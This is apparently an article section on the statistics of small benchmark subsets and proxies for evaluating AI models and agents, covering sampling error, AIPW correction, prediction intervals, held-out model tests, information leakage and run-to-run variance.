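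A hand-picked subset, unlike a random one, has no guarantee that its errors would average out over repeated draws, because it isn't drawn by chance. If its items are too easy for a model, they will be too easy every time the model takes them. Choosing the best-looking of many random subsets also loses the strict guarantee, though it may reduce the error.

This difference matters more as subsets grow. *Random Is Almost Enough?* measured the MAE of several methods on 44 text benchmarks and 10 agent benchmarks.

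| Share of items kept | 2% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: random sample | 7.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Text: Anchor Points | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Agents: random sample | 13.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Agents: Anchor Points | 12.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With 2% of the items, Anchor Points and a random sample have similar errors. With half of the items, Anchor Points still has an error of 4.7 points on the text benchmarks, over four times that of a random sample. We would expect this if part of its error is systematic, because adding items doesn't average that part away.

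A random subset is unbiased in the sense that its error averages to zero over many draws. The bias in the earlier formula is the error of one particular subset averaged over many models, which is almost never exactly zero because the models' scores share a common shift.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* shows that if s is the standard deviation of this shift over many draws, the chance that the MAE exceeds t points is at least about 2Φ(−t/s), where Φ is again the normal probability. For 100 random items from a very large benchmark, models that score about 70%, and a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, s is about 3.2 points, so at least about 12% of such subsets have an MAE above 5 points. Testing more models doesn't reduce this risk, because they are all tested on the same items.

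### Correcting a prediction with a random sample

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* combines the accuracy of a prediction with the protection against bias that a random sample gives. It uses augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which statisticians developed for other problems. "Propensity" is the chance that an item enters the sample, which is the same for every item here.

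The new model takes n random items out of N. We also need a predicted score for the model on every item, including those it didn't take. The estimate is then

estimate = sample mean + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on the other items − mean prediction on the sampled items)

Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 items drawn from a benchmark of 500. As a simple prediction for each item, we use the share of source models that solved it. This share averages 64% on the 50 sampled items but only 55% on the other 450, so the sample was too easy. The estimate is

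60 + 0.9 × (55 − 64) = 51.9%

If we make the predictions before drawing the sample, this estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Averaged over all possible samples, the mean prediction is the same for sampled and unsampled items, so the correction averages to zero. Poor predictions can still make individual estimates noisier.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* uses a better predictor. For each new model, it fits a ridge regression on the 50 or so items the model has taken, predicting the model's score on an item from the source models' scores on the same item. The correction then reuses the same answers, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. It is still consistent, meaning that it approaches the true score as the sample grows. Fitting the predictor on one half of the sample and correcting with the other half would avoid this reuse.

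The method can reduce the sample mean's variance by a fraction of up to ρ² / (1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual item scores. With ρ = 0.6 and 50 of 500 items (n = 50, N = 500), the variance falls by up to 33% and the standard error by up to 18%.

The study tested this on 19 benchmarks and drew the source and new models at random from the same pool. These are the average errors in points.

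| Items taken by each new model | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Random sample with regression on full scores | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Ordinary regression was the most accurate of the three on these models, but unlike AIPW, it doesn't protect against a misleading predictor. That protection matters when new models are stronger than the source models.

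AIPW is closely related to prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a small number of real measurements. In AI evaluation, the predictions can also be grades that a language model gives to answers, and the real measurements can be human grades for a random sample of those answers.

### Prediction intervals

A single predicted score doesn't show how far off it might be. A 90% prediction interval is a range that should contain the reference score in 90% of cases. For the mean of a random sample, an approximate interval is

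sample mean ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

where p is the sample mean as a fraction. For the model that solved 60% of 50 items out of 500, this gives 60 ± 10.8, or 49% to 71%. If it has to reach 50% on the reference, the sample can't settle the matter, and the team should run more items.

Sampling theory doesn't cover the errors of other proxies, so for these we can use conformal prediction, which builds an interval from the proxy's errors on other models. We take K calibration models that weren't used to build the proxy, sort the sizes of the proxy's errors on them from smallest to largest, and find the one at position 0.9 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 19 calibration models, that is the 18th smallest. If it is 6 points, the interval for a new model is its predicted score ± 6 points. Such intervals contain the reference score at least 90% of the time on average, if the new model is like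 a random draw from the same population as the calibration models. With nine calibration models, we have to use the largest error, and with fewer than nine, this method can't give a 90% interval.

An interval can also be wider for models that are harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use their reliability estimates to calibrate a 90% interval for each predicted score.

To test the coverage of the intervals, we count how many reference scores fall inside them for further models that were not used to build or calibrate the proxy. If the true coverage is 90%, about 18 of 20 scores should fall inside, and there is only a 4% chance that 15 or fewer will. Three held-out models, as in EvalBuilder, are too few to test coverage well, because all three scores would fall inside 34% of the time even if the true coverage were only 70%.

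When models take the same random subset, their scores share a common shift, so their intervals tend to miss the reference scores together. The intervals from one subset might contain the reference scores of nearly all the models, and those from the next subset only half. Testing a sampling method's coverage therefore requires many random subsets as well as many models.

The width of the intervals matters too, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the reference score. If the proxy's intervals are no narrower than the range containing the middle 90% of the source models' reference scores, running the proxy adds little information about the reference score.

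Coverage can also be good overall but poor for the strongest models, which is a particular risk with shrinkage. If the intervals contain the reference scores of 39 of 40 ordinary models but only 6 of the 10 strongest, overall coverage is still 90%. A team that plans to evaluate strong models should check coverage for those models separately.

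## Does the agreement hold for models that played no part in building the proxy?

Most people who use a proxy want to evaluate a model newer than the proxy. Agreement on the models used to build the proxy is weak evidence of agreement on a newer one, because a builder who can choose from hundreds or thousands of items and has only a few models to match can find a selection that fits them by luck.

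### How luck produces agreement

Suppose a builder tries 10,000 subsets that have nothing to do with ability, so each one ranks the models in a random order. Seven source models have 5,040 possible rankings, so there is an 86% chance that at least one subset reproduces the reference ranking exactly. That subset would have only a one-in-six chance of ranking three new models correctly. With 30 source models, perfect agreement by luck is practically impossible, but the best of the 10,000 subsets would typically reach a rank correlation of about 0.6.

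Real subsets do measure something, but luck adds to their agreement with the reference scores. In one EvalBuilder session, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched a large pool of its own tasks for SWE-bench Verified and found nine whose scores matched the pattern of the source models' reference scores. It then added 31 tasks on which all source models scored the same, to reach the required minimum of 40. The resulting set ordered 90% of source-model pairs correctly on the saved answers. In the final test, the proxy developed from this version correctly ordered only 32% of the pairs that included a held-out model.

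Ndzomga saw a similar effect with greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of the source agents' scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents and 89 tasks, greedy selection had the highest average rank correlation of any method (0.99). On Online Mind2Web, with 22 agents and 300 tasks, it averaged only 0.61, while random subsets of the same size averaged 0.81. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if greedy selection fits more chance variation in the source agents' scores when there are many tasks and few agents.

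A small group of source models also makes it hard to tell questions apart. Ten models can produce only 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers, so the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro average about 12 per pattern. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by using the source models' internal activations, which contain more detail than right-or-wrong scores. With ten source models, the question subsets they selected usually ranked held-out models better than subsets from older methods did. But they drew the source and held-out models at random from the same pool, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a stronger generation of models.

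### Five ways to hold models out

The table goes from the mildest test to the most severe.

| Held-out models | Procedure | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Divide one pool of models by chance | The proxy works for models like the source models |
| Leave one out | Build without one model, test on it, repeat for each model | The building method works for such models |
| Leave a family out | Hold out all models from one developer, or all agents with one scaffold | The agreement doesn't depend on close relatives |
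| Later release date | Build on older models, test on newer ones | The proxy would have worked for the models that came next |
| Stronger models | Build on weak models, test on models that beat all of them | The proxy can measure progress beyond what its builder had seen |

Random splits and leave-one-out validation test interpolation, which means applying a proxy to models similar to those used to build it. Extrapolation means applying it to models stronger than any of those. A split by model family or release date can test either, because a new family may be no stronger than the old ones and a recent release may be a small, weak model.

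Leave-one-out suits small collections of models because each build uses all but one of them. But every round can select different items, so the result describes the building method and leaves the team's final proxy untested. Testing that proxy requires models kept out of the whole process.

Splitting models by release date comes closest to real use, but the results can be hard to interpret. The split may leave fewer models for building the proxy, which alone can make it worse. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which uses a few whole benchmarks to predict a model's other results, therefore compares each release-date split with 50 random splits into groups of the same sizes. It also points out that newer models can differ from older ones as a group. If we calculate R² against the older models' average, a proxy scores higher merely for detecting that general shift. Using the newer models'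 own average avoids this. Missing scores can also mean that selection methods are tested on different models. At the July 2024 cutoff, the benchmarks picked by one method had results for 65 newer models, while those picked by another had results for only 12.

Agreement doesn't always drop much for newer models. In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built subsets of multilingual benchmarks meant to preserve each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. They held out the ten newest of about 40 models and used only older models from other checkpoint groups as sources. With 5% of the items, the correlation between a model's estimated and true profiles averaged 0.82, compared with 0.84 under random splits.

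Groups of tasks can keep the same order of difficulty across model generations even when their success rates change. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) selects tasks using past runs and tests the selection only on later ones. One group's success rate was 10% in the run used for selection and 42% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the groups that were harder in the earlier run were still harder in the later ones.

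Ndzomga also predicted each agent's result from the agents submitted before it. With the best selection method for each benchmark, these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.90 and an average R² of 0.71. Ordinary random splits, which should be easier, had the same rank correlation but an R² of only 0.54. A likely reason is that most of the benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents, so a random fifth contained three to eight. R² can fall sharply when such a small group happens to have similar scores, so a lower R² doesn't necessarily mean that a split is harder.

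Ndzomga's test by date was also easier than it sounds, because he reselected the tasks before each new agent. A proxy that stays fixed for a year has to work for agents that differ much more from the ones used to build it. He observed that the selections got worse as agents improved, and he recommends running the full benchmark after any large jump in capability.

### Eleven methods on similar and on stronger models

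Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compares interpolation and extrapolation across 11 methods and 19 benchmarks, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Each new model answers 50 items.

The interpolation test used a random 75% of the models as source models and the other 25% as new ones. The extrapolation test used source models from the lower half of the ranking and the top 30% as new ones. The researchers repeated both tests 100 times. These are the average errors in points.

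| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso (regression that keeps at most 50 items) | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Joint optimisation of items and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Principal component analysis, to fill in missing scores | 3.7 | 14.9 |
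| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response theory alone | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory blended with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |

On similar models, adding ridge regression to a random sample reduced the error by 37%, averaged over the benchmarks. Searching 10,000 samples for the best one increased the reduction only to 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how answers on the sample relate to full scores, rather than from the choice of items.

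On stronger models, the same regression had roughly three times the error of the plain mean. It had learned the relationship from weak models, and regression also pulls high scores towards the source models' average. In an example with ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, all source models had an accuracy below 80%. The regression worked well for new models below 80%, but its predictions were much worse for models above that.

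Adding items didn't fix the regression's large error on stronger models. Going from 50 items to 200 quadrupled the cost per model but reduced that error only from 13.6 points to 11.1. The plain mean's error on the same models fell from 4.6 points to 2.0.

AIPW, which uses the random sample to correct its predictions, was the only method that still beat the plain mean on average. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by only 13%, and the advantage shrank to 2% with 200 items. The *tinyBenchmarks* method, which blends item response theory with a weighted average, was about as accurate as the plain mean. Its formula can represent a model with a higher ability than any source model, which may be why it degraded much less than regression.

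The study also concludes that no method beats a plain random sample with twice as many items, even on similar models. Its own averages contradict this for the smallest samples, where regression on 50 items was off by 2.9 points and the mean of 100 random items was off by 3.3. Regression on 100 items and the mean of 200 random items were about equally accurate (both off by 2.1 points). The conclusion holds for stronger models, where the best method with 50 items was off by 4.0 points and the mean of 100 random items was off by 3.1.

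### The role of model similarity

A model's score is only part of what makes it resemble the source models. Two models that both score 70% may fail the same items or quite different ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* measures how often two models agree on an item, meaning that both solve it or both fail it, and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

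If one model solves 80% of the items and another 60%, and their successes are independent, we expect them to agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56) / 0.44 = 0.5. A new model's similarity to the source models is the average of its similarity to each one.

A large gap in scores limits how similar two models can be. A model that scores 90% and a source model that scores 50% can agree on at most 60% of items. Their expected agreement is 50%, so their similarity can't exceed 0.2. Much stronger models are therefore always dissimilar to the source models by this measure, but a new model with an ordinary score can be dissimilar too.

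Models less similar to the source models had larger errors with almost every method except the plain random mean. (The study divides each error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's score, because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate.) For random sampling with regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW was also affected, because it gains nothing from source models that don't help predict the new model's answers. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than a plain sample of 100, but a higher error for the least similar models.

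Mathematical guarantees for predictions often assume that the new model is a random draw from the same population as the source models. Helm and colleagues use this assumption to prove that their method, which compares the content of models' responses, makes efficient use of a limited number of queries. The assumption does not hold for a new generation of models.

### Is a new family as hard as a stronger model?

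Bowyer and colleagues ran both tests on the same public leaderboard, using 30 source models and 10% of the items. For extrapolation, they took the source models from the bottom half of the ranking and tested on the models in the top 30%. The first row of the table shows results for their own method.

| Method | RMSE, similar models | RMSE, stronger models | tau, similar models | tau, stronger models |
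|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative items with kernel ridge | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 2.4 | 4.3 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Mean of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On stronger models, the method that was best on similar models had about three times the error of a plain random mean. The plain mean beat every method except AIPW, and the difference between those two was within the margin of error.

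Kernel ridge also ranked the models less accurately, with the share of pairs in the right order falling from about 92% to 76%. Some of that drop could be expected because the top 30% of models lie closer together than the full range. But the narrower range can't explain a drop this large, since tau for the plain random mean fell only from 0.77 to 0.76 on the same models. Subsets and formulas that depend on the source models can therefore get the order of strong models wrong as well as their scores. This is less encouraging than Ndzomga's finding that rankings of agents are mostly preserved.

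When Bowyer and colleagues drew the source models from the bottom 70%, right up to the tested group, their method's error was still 8.6 points, so the gap between the source models and the new ones wasn't the main cause.

Testing on a new model family made far less difference. Bowyer and colleagues held out five families in turn, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, while the source models still covered the range of scores. Their method's error was 1.9 points whether or not the source models included models from the tested family. Without them, the error rose from 2.3 to 2.6 points for *tinyBenchmarks* and from 4.5 to 5.4 for Anchor Points. This suggests that for question-and-answer benchmarks, covering the range of ability matters more than covering every developer. However, some related models have different family names, because developers also release models trained on another family's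 outputs.

### What EvalBuilder's held-out figure contains

Zhu and colleagues report pairwise accuracy separately for pairs of source models and for pairs with at least one held-out model, using new answers in both cases.

| Builder | Terminal-Bench 2.1: source pairs | Terminal-Bench 2.1: pairs with held-out models | SWE-bench Verified: source pairs | SWE-bench Verified: pairs with held-out models |
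|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proxy for SWE-bench Verified had the best result on source models and the worst on held-out ones, where it ordered 3 of 22 pairs correctly. The 22 pairs are not independent evidence that the proxy is worse than guessing, because each includes at least one of the same three models, and badly misranking those three is enough to produce the whole result.

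Half of the ten proxies did better on pairs with held-out models than on source pairs, but this doesn't mean they generalise well. Overall, the proxies put 56% of source pairs and 51% of the others in the right order, both close to guessing, and with three held-out models, chance alone can change a result a lot.

The held-out figure also combines comparisons between held-out and source models with comparisons among the held-out models themselves. With three held-out and seven source models, there are 21 pairs of the first kind but only three of the second. If the held-out models are the three best and a proxy gives them all the same top score, it would order 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, or 88%, but be useless for choosing among those three.

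Claude Opus 4.7's proxy for SWE-bench Verified ordered 68% of pairs correctly. That combines 15 of 19 pairs in which one model was held out and the other was used to build the proxy, and 0 of 3 pairs among the held-out models, which were tied. The proxy could help somewhat in judging whether a new model was better than an old one, but not in choosing between two new models. A report should give the two figures separately, and a study should hold out more models, since ten would form 45 pairs among themselves.

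### How information leaks into the test

A split protects against luck only if the builder makes every choice without the held-out models. If the builder selects items using all the models and splits them afterwards, the held-out models' results will already have influenced the selection. The same problem arises if the builder uses all the models for less obvious steps, such as removing items that no model solves or calculating how hard each item is. Ndzomga avoids this by repeating the selection inside each split, including the decision on how many tasks to keep.

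Test data can also leak through the choice of settings. Bowyer and colleagues tried seven values for one setting of their selection method and kept the one that worked best in the same experiments they used for their main results. This probably makes their method look slightly better than it is, though hardly enough to explain its lead on similar models. Liu and colleagues fixed their settings in advance and later found that other values would have worked better for their main goal, which is a good sign that they hadn't tuned the settings on the test.

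If closely related models appear on both sides of a split, the test measures agreement on familiar models rather than new ones. One dataset that Bowyer and colleagues use has 84 rows, from 21 models each run at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are). If they had picked 52 rows at random as sources for building the proxy, about 95% of the held-out rows would have had the same model among the sources at another temperature. They instead kept all versions of a model on the same side. Holding out a scaffold when testing agents has a similar problem, because the same language model may remain among the source agents in a different scaffold.

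EvalBuilder has several such links. GPT-5.4 received answers from the held-out model Kimi-K2.6 in one session, and that model's predecessor, Kimi-K2.5, was officially a source model. Claude Opus 4.7 was both a builder and a held-out model, so its two proxies tested it on tasks it had written. A model may well agree with its own reference answers, which would raise the held-out figure if the model also ranks high on the real benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7's proxies had the best held-out result on Terminal-Bench and tied for the best on SWE-bench Verified, but we can't tell whether agreement with its own answers contributed.

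A held-out set becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it to choose between versions of a proxy. Suppose a team tests ten versions on three held-out models and reports the best, but each version ranks models at random. Each has a 1 in 6 chance of ranking all three correctly, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. This can happen without cheating if the team looks at the result, revises the proxy and tests again. The usual solution is to divide the models into three groups: one for building the proxy, one for comparing versions, and one for a single test at the end.

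### When interpolation is enough

Bowyer and colleagues respond to the poor results on stronger models by arguing that many users never need to extrapolate. A developer training a model wants to test every checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) on dozens of benchmarks. The final model may be far from the best available, and many finished models may already have scores above and below it. A regression that works only within the range of its source models is then a sensible choice, and it is roughly twice as accurate as a plain random mean.

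This argument is sound if the source models cover the scores that the training run will reach. If a run goes from 30% to 65% and the source models range from 25% to 75%, every checkpoint lies inside the range. But if the source models are the run's own early checkpoints, with scores up to 50%, checkpoints above 50% are stronger than any source model, and the developer is extrapolating. Bowyer and colleagues tested finished models from public leaderboards, and half-trained checkpoints may fail different items than finished models with the same score. Running the full benchmark on a few checkpoints, including a late one, would show whether they do.

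When the items are a random sample, the developer can also check the regression's prediction against the plain mean of the same answers. With 200 items and a score near 70%, the plain mean has a standard error of about 3 points, while regression was off by 11 points on average for stronger models. If the two estimates for a new checkpoint are 10 points apart, the developer should trust the plain mean and run more items.

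## Does the agreement hold when the models answer again, or when the questions are new?

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a proxy that matched the reference on one set of answers may not match it on another. We can check this by collecting new answers to the same items. A separate test with new items shows whether the agreement depends on the particular questions in the reference.

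Testing on new items also means collecting new answers, so a drop in agreement could come from the items or the answers. Collecting new answers to the old items first shows how much agreement drops because of the answers alone. That is enough for a team that only wants a stand-in for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, but a team that wants to know which model is better at fixing software in general also needs new items.

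### Selecting items also selects their accidents

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. In the saved run, A solves 54 tasks and B solves 50. A alone solved 27 tasks, B alone solved 23, both solved 27, and neither solved the remaining 23. Someone building a 20-task benchmark to reproduce A's lead could pick every task from the 27 that only A solved. On the saved answers, A scores 100% and B 0%. When the models answer again, each solves about ten of the 20 tasks, and either may score higher.

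Any search for items whose results match the reference ranking favours items on which chance helped the higher-ranked models. Repeated runs make such accidents visible. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) used saved results from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks and four runs of each task for every combination of model and reasoning setting. For each task, Conn drew one of the four runs at random for every combination, correlated the results with the full-benchmark scores, and repeated this 10,000 times. Conn then ranked tasks by the fifth percentile of these correlations, so a task ranks high only if nearly every draw gives a strong correlation. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached 0.50 on this measure, and the median was 0.32. With a single run per task, a benchmark builder could easily mistake a task that correlated strongly by chance for one of those 22.

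### A subset shares its errors with the full benchmark

Even a subset that nobody tuned can appear to match the full benchmark better than it does if both scores come from the same run. A lucky success on a task in the subset raises both scores, which is known as the part-whole problem.

We can calculate its size. If a model solves an item with probability p, its result varies between runs with variance p(1 − p). Let v be the average of this variance over the items, and let T be the variance of the models' true success rates. Suppose a subset of n items has exactly the same true success rate as the full N items for every model, so it is as good as a subset can be. The expected correlation between the two scores is then

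same run: √[(T + v/N) / (T + v/n)]

separate runs: T / √[(T + v/N) × (T + v/n)]

The table shows the result for 100 of 500 tasks with v = 0.11, a realistic value for coding agents. The shares of pairs in the right order assume normally distributed scores.

| Standard deviation of the models' true success rates | Correlation, same run | Correlation, separate runs | Pairs in order, same run | Pairs in order, separate runs |
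|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 | 0.94 | 91% | 89% |
| 4 points | 0.82 | 0.72 | 81% | 76% |
| 1.5 points | 0.58 | 0.29 | 70% | 59% |
| 0 points | 0.45 | 0 | 65% | 50% |

In the last row, all the models are equally good, yet the subset appears to order 65% of pairs correctly. The figure would be 75% if the subset contained half of the tasks. This spurious agreement hardly matters for models that differ widely, but it can double the correlation for models on a shortlist.

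Testing on held-out models keeps chance patterns in the models used to choose the subset from inflating the agreement. It doesn't remove the part-whole problem, because a held-out model's answers on the subset are still part of its full score. This problem can affect any study that takes both scores from one set of saved answers, as Yauney and colleagues do in their main experiments. The effect is small if the models give nearly the same answers every time. The proxies in EvalBuilder avoid the problem because they share no tasks with the reference.

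### What psychologists learned from short IQ tests

Psychologists met the same problem when they shortened intelligence tests by keeping only some of the parts. Aubry and Bourdin (2018), in *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children*, explain that measurement error shared by the short and full tests artificially raises their correlation. They correct for it with a modified version of a formula that P. Levy published in 1967. Applied to our case, the idea is to subtract the shared error:

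corrected correlation = correlation − (v/N) / (σ_proxy × σ_reference)

For the row with 4 points, this gives 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72, the value for separate runs. The correction requires an estimate of v and is easy to get wrong. *Clarifying problems and offering solutions for correlated error* (2008) found that researchers had misapplied Levy's formula and corrected too much.

A more direct solution is to give the short test separately. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, criticised their field for being too optimistic that a short test inherits the long one's validity, and wanted researchers to test short forms on an independent sample. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* agrees that this is the correct test but predicts similar results without it, because fatigue and loss of motivation affect long tests more than short ones. Fatigue may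 have that effect, but this doesn't answer the objection about shared errors.

The way a short test is given can also affect its scores. Plumridge (1994), in *Two- and Four-Subtest Short Forms of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Revised*, tested 80 students in four groups of 20. Some took the parts of a short form first, then the rest of the test. Others took the standard test, and Plumridge calculated their short-form scores from it. For one two-part form, the calculated score was about 6 points above the full IQ, but the score from the group that took those parts first was less than a point above it. The four-part forms showed no significant difference, and an earlier experiment had found the opposite effect for the same two-part form, which overestimated IQ more when it came first. The short form also counted towards the full score in every group, so the experiment tests for changes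 in people's behaviour but doesn't remove the errors the two scores share.

### EvalBuilder on saved and new answers

Zhu and colleagues recorded how well drafts of each proxy ranked the source models on the builder's saved answers. For five of the ten proxies, we can compare those results with the final test on fresh responses from the same models.

| Proxy | Saved answers | Fresh responses | Changes in between |
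|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 18 of 20 pairs (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | None, both results are for the final version |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | Two more rounds of edits, which the builder reported undoing |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 14 of 21 (67%) | The set grew from 49 to 50 tasks |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | 15 of 20 (75%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | The builder revised the scoring |
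| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | None in the saved tasks and scoring program |

The four proxies that looked good on saved answers all got worse, and the one that looked worse than guessing improved. We would expect this pattern if much of the agreement or disagreement on the saved answers was due to chance. In the last row, six more pairs came out right with no change to the tasks or the scoring program, so part of the fall in the other rows may be ordinary variation between runs. Later edits may explain another part, except for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's SWE-bench proxy.

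The collection method also changed, from scripts the builders had written themselves to one procedure for all models in the final test. In GPT-5.4's session for SWE-bench Verified, the scripts joined a model's reasoning to its final answer. When the builder collected an answer again, one script kept the new version only if it was at least as long as the old one. This rule may have been meant to replace answers that had been cut off, but it also favours long answers. If answer lengths vary randomly around an average, the longer of two answers is typically 0.56 standard deviations above that average. GPT-5.4's scoring program took account of length and keywords, so the rule could change the scores without any change in answer quality.

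Some of the saved answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash were also incomplete, and one stopped in the middle of a condition in the code. The final test accepted only complete answers and allowed more output when a model reached its limit. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average then rose towards those of the other models, and much of the apparent separation disappeared, because the proxy had partly been separating the models by whether their answers were cut off.

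### An unseen half of the benchmark

Yauney and colleagues selected their subsets from a random half of each benchmark, then checked whether the subsets predicted the models' order on the new items in the other half.

When questions were selected from a whole benchmark, the MDAD (the smallest accuracy gap at which the proxy is reliable) rose by at most half a point on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard. It rose more on GPQA, which has only 448 questions. When questions were selected within each subject separately, the average rise on MMLU-Pro over all subset sizes was modest.

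| Method | Increase in MDAD | Increase in score error | Decrease in tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.18 points | 0.65 points | 0.039 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 1.07 points | 0.74 points | 0.038 |
| Anchor Points | 0.37 points | 0.31 points | 0.014 |

Random subsets lost at least as much MDAD as the others, although a random draw can't overfit its items. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause, and sampling theory suggests one. A random subset of n items belongs to the half from which it came, which makes it resemble that half. It has no such link with the other half, which is also a limited sample with its own accidents. If each half has M items, the standard error of a subset's score grows by a factor of

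√[(M + n) / (M − n)]

when we compare it with the unseen half instead of its own.

| 100 random items from | Items in each half | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro as a whole | 6,016 | 1.02 |
| An average MMLU-Pro subject | 430 | 1.27 |
| GPQA | 224 | 1.62 |

This matches the results, which show almost no loss for large benchmarks and more for small ones. For 20 tasks chosen from half of Terminal-Bench, the factor would be about 1.6, so even a sound proxy would look clearly worse on the unseen half. A random subset of the same size therefore gives a useful comparison. If the selected subset loses much more than the random one, the selection probably fitted the particular items.

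Comparing two halves of one benchmark is a mild test of whether the agreement holds on new questions, because both halves have the same authors, topics and age. Questions written later can differ more, especially if models have seen solutions to the old ones. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

### How much agents vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how much scores vary between identical runs. The paper tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, with ten runs per combination and 60,000 attempts in total. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

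Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change a word, which may change everything the agent does afterwards. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one searched a specific file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second run solved the task. Temperature 0 can also change the average score, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% for one model, so a team can't adopt that setting just to get steadier scores.

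*WatchPoint* (2026) contains an accidental experiment of the same kind. It compares a coding agent with and without feedback from a simulated user, who steps in only after the first attempt fails, so the first attempts should have been identical. But at temperature 0, the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With another model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

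An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks are not. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 scenarios, and its quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. But 15 scenarios passed a formal check every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results. The score on a small proxy made up mostly of scenarios with mixed results would vary far more between runs than the score on the full set.

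We can use these figures to estimate the noise in a small proxy. If a model solves a task with probability p, two runs give different results on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance between runs is p(1 − p), so the average variance per task, v, is half the share of tasks whose results change. It is about 0.06 in *WatchPoint*. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies v = 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11. The standard deviation of a score on n tasks is √(v/n), or between 3.4 and 4.7 points for a proxy with 50 similar tasks, excluding any error from the choice of tasks.

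Small improvements therefore take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about nine full runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference. When Conn used a small task set to improve an agent's instructions, the agent's score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but this gain could easily be chance (p = 0.33). There was much stronger evidence that cost fell, from $4.18 to $1.75 (p = 0.008).

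### The computer can change the score

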